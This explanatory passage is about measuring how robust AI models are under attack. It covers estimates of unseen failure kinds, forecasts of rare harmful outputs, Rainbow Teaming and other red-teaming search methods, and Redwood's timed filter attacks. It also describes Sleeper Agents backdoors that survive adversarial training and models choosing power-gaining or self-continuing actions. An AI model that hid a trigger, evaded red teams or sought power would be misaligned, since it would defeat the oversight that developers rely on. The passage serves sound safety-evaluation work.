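Suppose that an attacker has produced 100 failures, and a reviewer has sorted them into 14 kinds:

| Times the kind appeared | 44 | 21 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such kinds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Six kinds of failure appeared only once, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 6%. Because six is a small count, the true chance could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

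To see why this works, let $p_k$ be the share of the attacker's failures that belong to kind $k$. The chance that kind $k$ hasn't appeared after $n$ failures is $(1-p_k)^n$, so the chance that the next failure is new is on average

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ draws is $\sum_k n\,p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Dividing this by $n$ gives $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after $n-1$ draws, which is almost the same as after $n$ draws.

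The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing, because the 6% could be one moderately common kind or a thousand rare ones. A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum of $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ missing kinds, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the example, the minimum is $36/6=6$.

The estimates from both formulas depend on the attacker as well as the reward model. If an attacker has learned only to repeat the prompt, 1,000 failures will all be of one kind and both formulas will give an estimate of zero, however many other flaws the reward model has.

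The answer also depends on what counts as one kind. The two Go studies describe 18 main attackers, of which one uses passing, one uses gifts and 16 use rings. The formula gives $2/18$, or 11%, if all the ring attacks count as one kind, and nearly 100% if each variation counts separately. Neither is a proper estimate, because most of these attackers started from earlier ones and so aren't independent. The second count is probably better for someone who cares about repairs, because retraining on one variation did not stop the next. A practical definition would be that two failures are of the same kind if retraining on one removes the other. Checking this takes a lot of computing, but a developer could do it for a sample of pairs.

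### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

A language model may answer billions of queries after release, but a typical test has a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict what would happen at the larger scale. Most of them worked at Anthropic, including Leike, who had led the 2018 proposal.

A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that produces a refusal, which a test normally records as a pass, might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it either by sampling many answers or, with much less computing, by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Even a test that produces no harmful answers can then show that some queries are more likely to produce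 one than others.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. It is roughly what to expect from the worst of $n$ queries. The researchers transform each probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and assume that the highest scores rise in a straight line with $\log n$. This would follow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, if the scores have a tail of a common type called Gumbel. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

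For a simple version with invented numbers, take a test of 1,000 queries in which the top 1% reach a probability of 0.0001 and the single worst one reaches 0.001. Between these points, $-\log Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of three quarters. If it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | $-\log Q$ | Probability for the worst query |
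|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

With one answer per query, the test would very probably have shown no failures. Even so, according to the forecast, a million queries are likely to include one that causes a failure about once in 20 attempts.

Risk can also accumulate across many queries that are each unlikely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately and found that it can be high even when no single query is dangerous.

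They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. Fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores did worse than the straight line, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and 72% of forecasts too low.

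In another test, the researchers forecast whether any of tens of thousands of system prompts would lead a model to choose an action that gained it power or kept it running. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

A developer can also use the method to choose between two attackers, by taking a small sample of queries from each and forecasting which will find the worse query for the same computing budget. The forecasts picked the right attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

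Like the rule of three, the forecast holds only for more queries of the same sort. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, and they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase. They note that optimising directly for a failure can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place. A forecast avoids the first problem but shares some of the second. If a model fails only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no test query comes near it, every measured probability may be tiny and the line will look normal.

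### Making an attacker look in more places

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few tactics, because using more earns them no extra reward. Suppose an attacker with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.02$ has two tactics, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80%. If it began by using them equally, full training would make it use the better one $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 150, times as often as the other. Bukharin and colleagues suspected that their attacks on reward models were too similar for a similar reason. As a remedy, Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a language model write many different goals for the attacker, and rewarded the attacker for attacks that achieved the given goal and differed from its earlier attempts.

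*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses a grid to force variety in the attacks it finds. One side lists types of risk, such as fraud or violence, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The method repeatedly takes a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it for another cell, and keeps the new version if a judge finds it more effective than the one already there. A single run can produce hundreds of different attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses a similar search to find situations in which game-playing agents make mistakes. Unlike the Go researchers' method, MADRID doesn't require training an attacker.

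The share of cells that contain a working attack is a simple measure of coverage, and the filled cells show the developer where attacks succeed. But an empty cell doesn't prove that the target is sound there, and somebody has to choose the categories in advance, as *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges. A grid for Go drawn up in 2021 would have had no row for rings, so a search could have filled every cell without finding KataGo's main weakness.

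*Neuron coverage* doesn't depend on human categories. It is the share of the target network's neurons that at least one test input has switched on, much as software testers measure which lines of a program their tests have run. But a neuron takes part in many different computations, so switching it on once tests very little. In principle, one input could switch on every neuron and give full coverage, with almost every combination of on and off still untested. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated image tests designed to raise neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the network's predictions towards a few classes.

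### Timing the search

A developer can also measure how much work it takes to find the next failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports such an experiment by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The experiment tested a filter for the output of a story-writing model. The filter had to reject any sentence in which a character is injured, and contractors tried to write an injury that it would accept. Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

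The researchers retrained the filter on about 19,000 examples from three rounds of attack and measured the average time per successful attack before and after. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Random testing couldn't detect this improvement. On a test set with 2,447 injuries, the original filter and the final one each missed two, and an intermediate version missed three. Even these numbers required about 100,000 labelled examples, because injuries were rare.

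Doubling the time is a small gain for a filter that must never fail. If each further doubling also took 19,000 examples, raising the time from 26 minutes to a working week would take more than 120,000 examples.

The times depend on the attacker as much as on the filter. The tool alone cut the time for the retrained filter from 44 minutes to 26. The contractors' later successes were often borderline, and the worst one in a small sample only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the filter themselves with other tricks, they found sentences that directly described injuries. Someone who had only the contractors' results would have thought the filter was safer than it was.

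The same caution applies to computing time in Go. Training the original ring attacker took 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version took only 293 days, because it started from an existing attacker that had taken 3,378 days to train. Together these come to 3,671 days, about two thirds more than the original attacker took, so the defence appears to have increased training time only if the earlier training is counted. A developer who reports search effort therefore needs to specify the attacker's skill, its tools and what it started from.

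### Retraining that hides failures

All these measures improve when failures become harder to find, even if retraining has not removed them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when the year in its prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

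For example, suppose a model misbehaves whenever its trigger appears and also, by mistake, on one in 50 prompts that resemble the trigger. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger finds only the mistakes. Retraining on them can teach the model to stop misbehaving altogether or merely to stop confusing those prompts with the trigger, and the two outcomes look the same on every prompt the attacker has tried. In the second case, the trigger still works, but the attacker finds no failures in the next 3,000 trials, no new kinds of failure appear, and the time to find a failure rises sharply.

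The main reply is that Hubinger and colleagues planted these failures. A reward model that overrates long answers has no such trigger, so training it against some long answers may well correct how it scores others. Two results also suggest that the failures left after retraining were there from the start. Attacks on Redwood's final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, and the ninth Go attacker also beat all the earlier versions of its target. But attackers found these failures, so the results can't rule out that retraining made others harder to find.

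*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether the result on adversarial training replicates and how far it generalises. It raises a similar worry that developers who fix each exploit they catch in a training environment, for example by rerunning a hack agent, are likely to leave the ones that are harder to catch. Its proposed experiments include building a model with a backdoor that resists adversarial training, then testing whether a red team with full access to the weights can find the backdoor.
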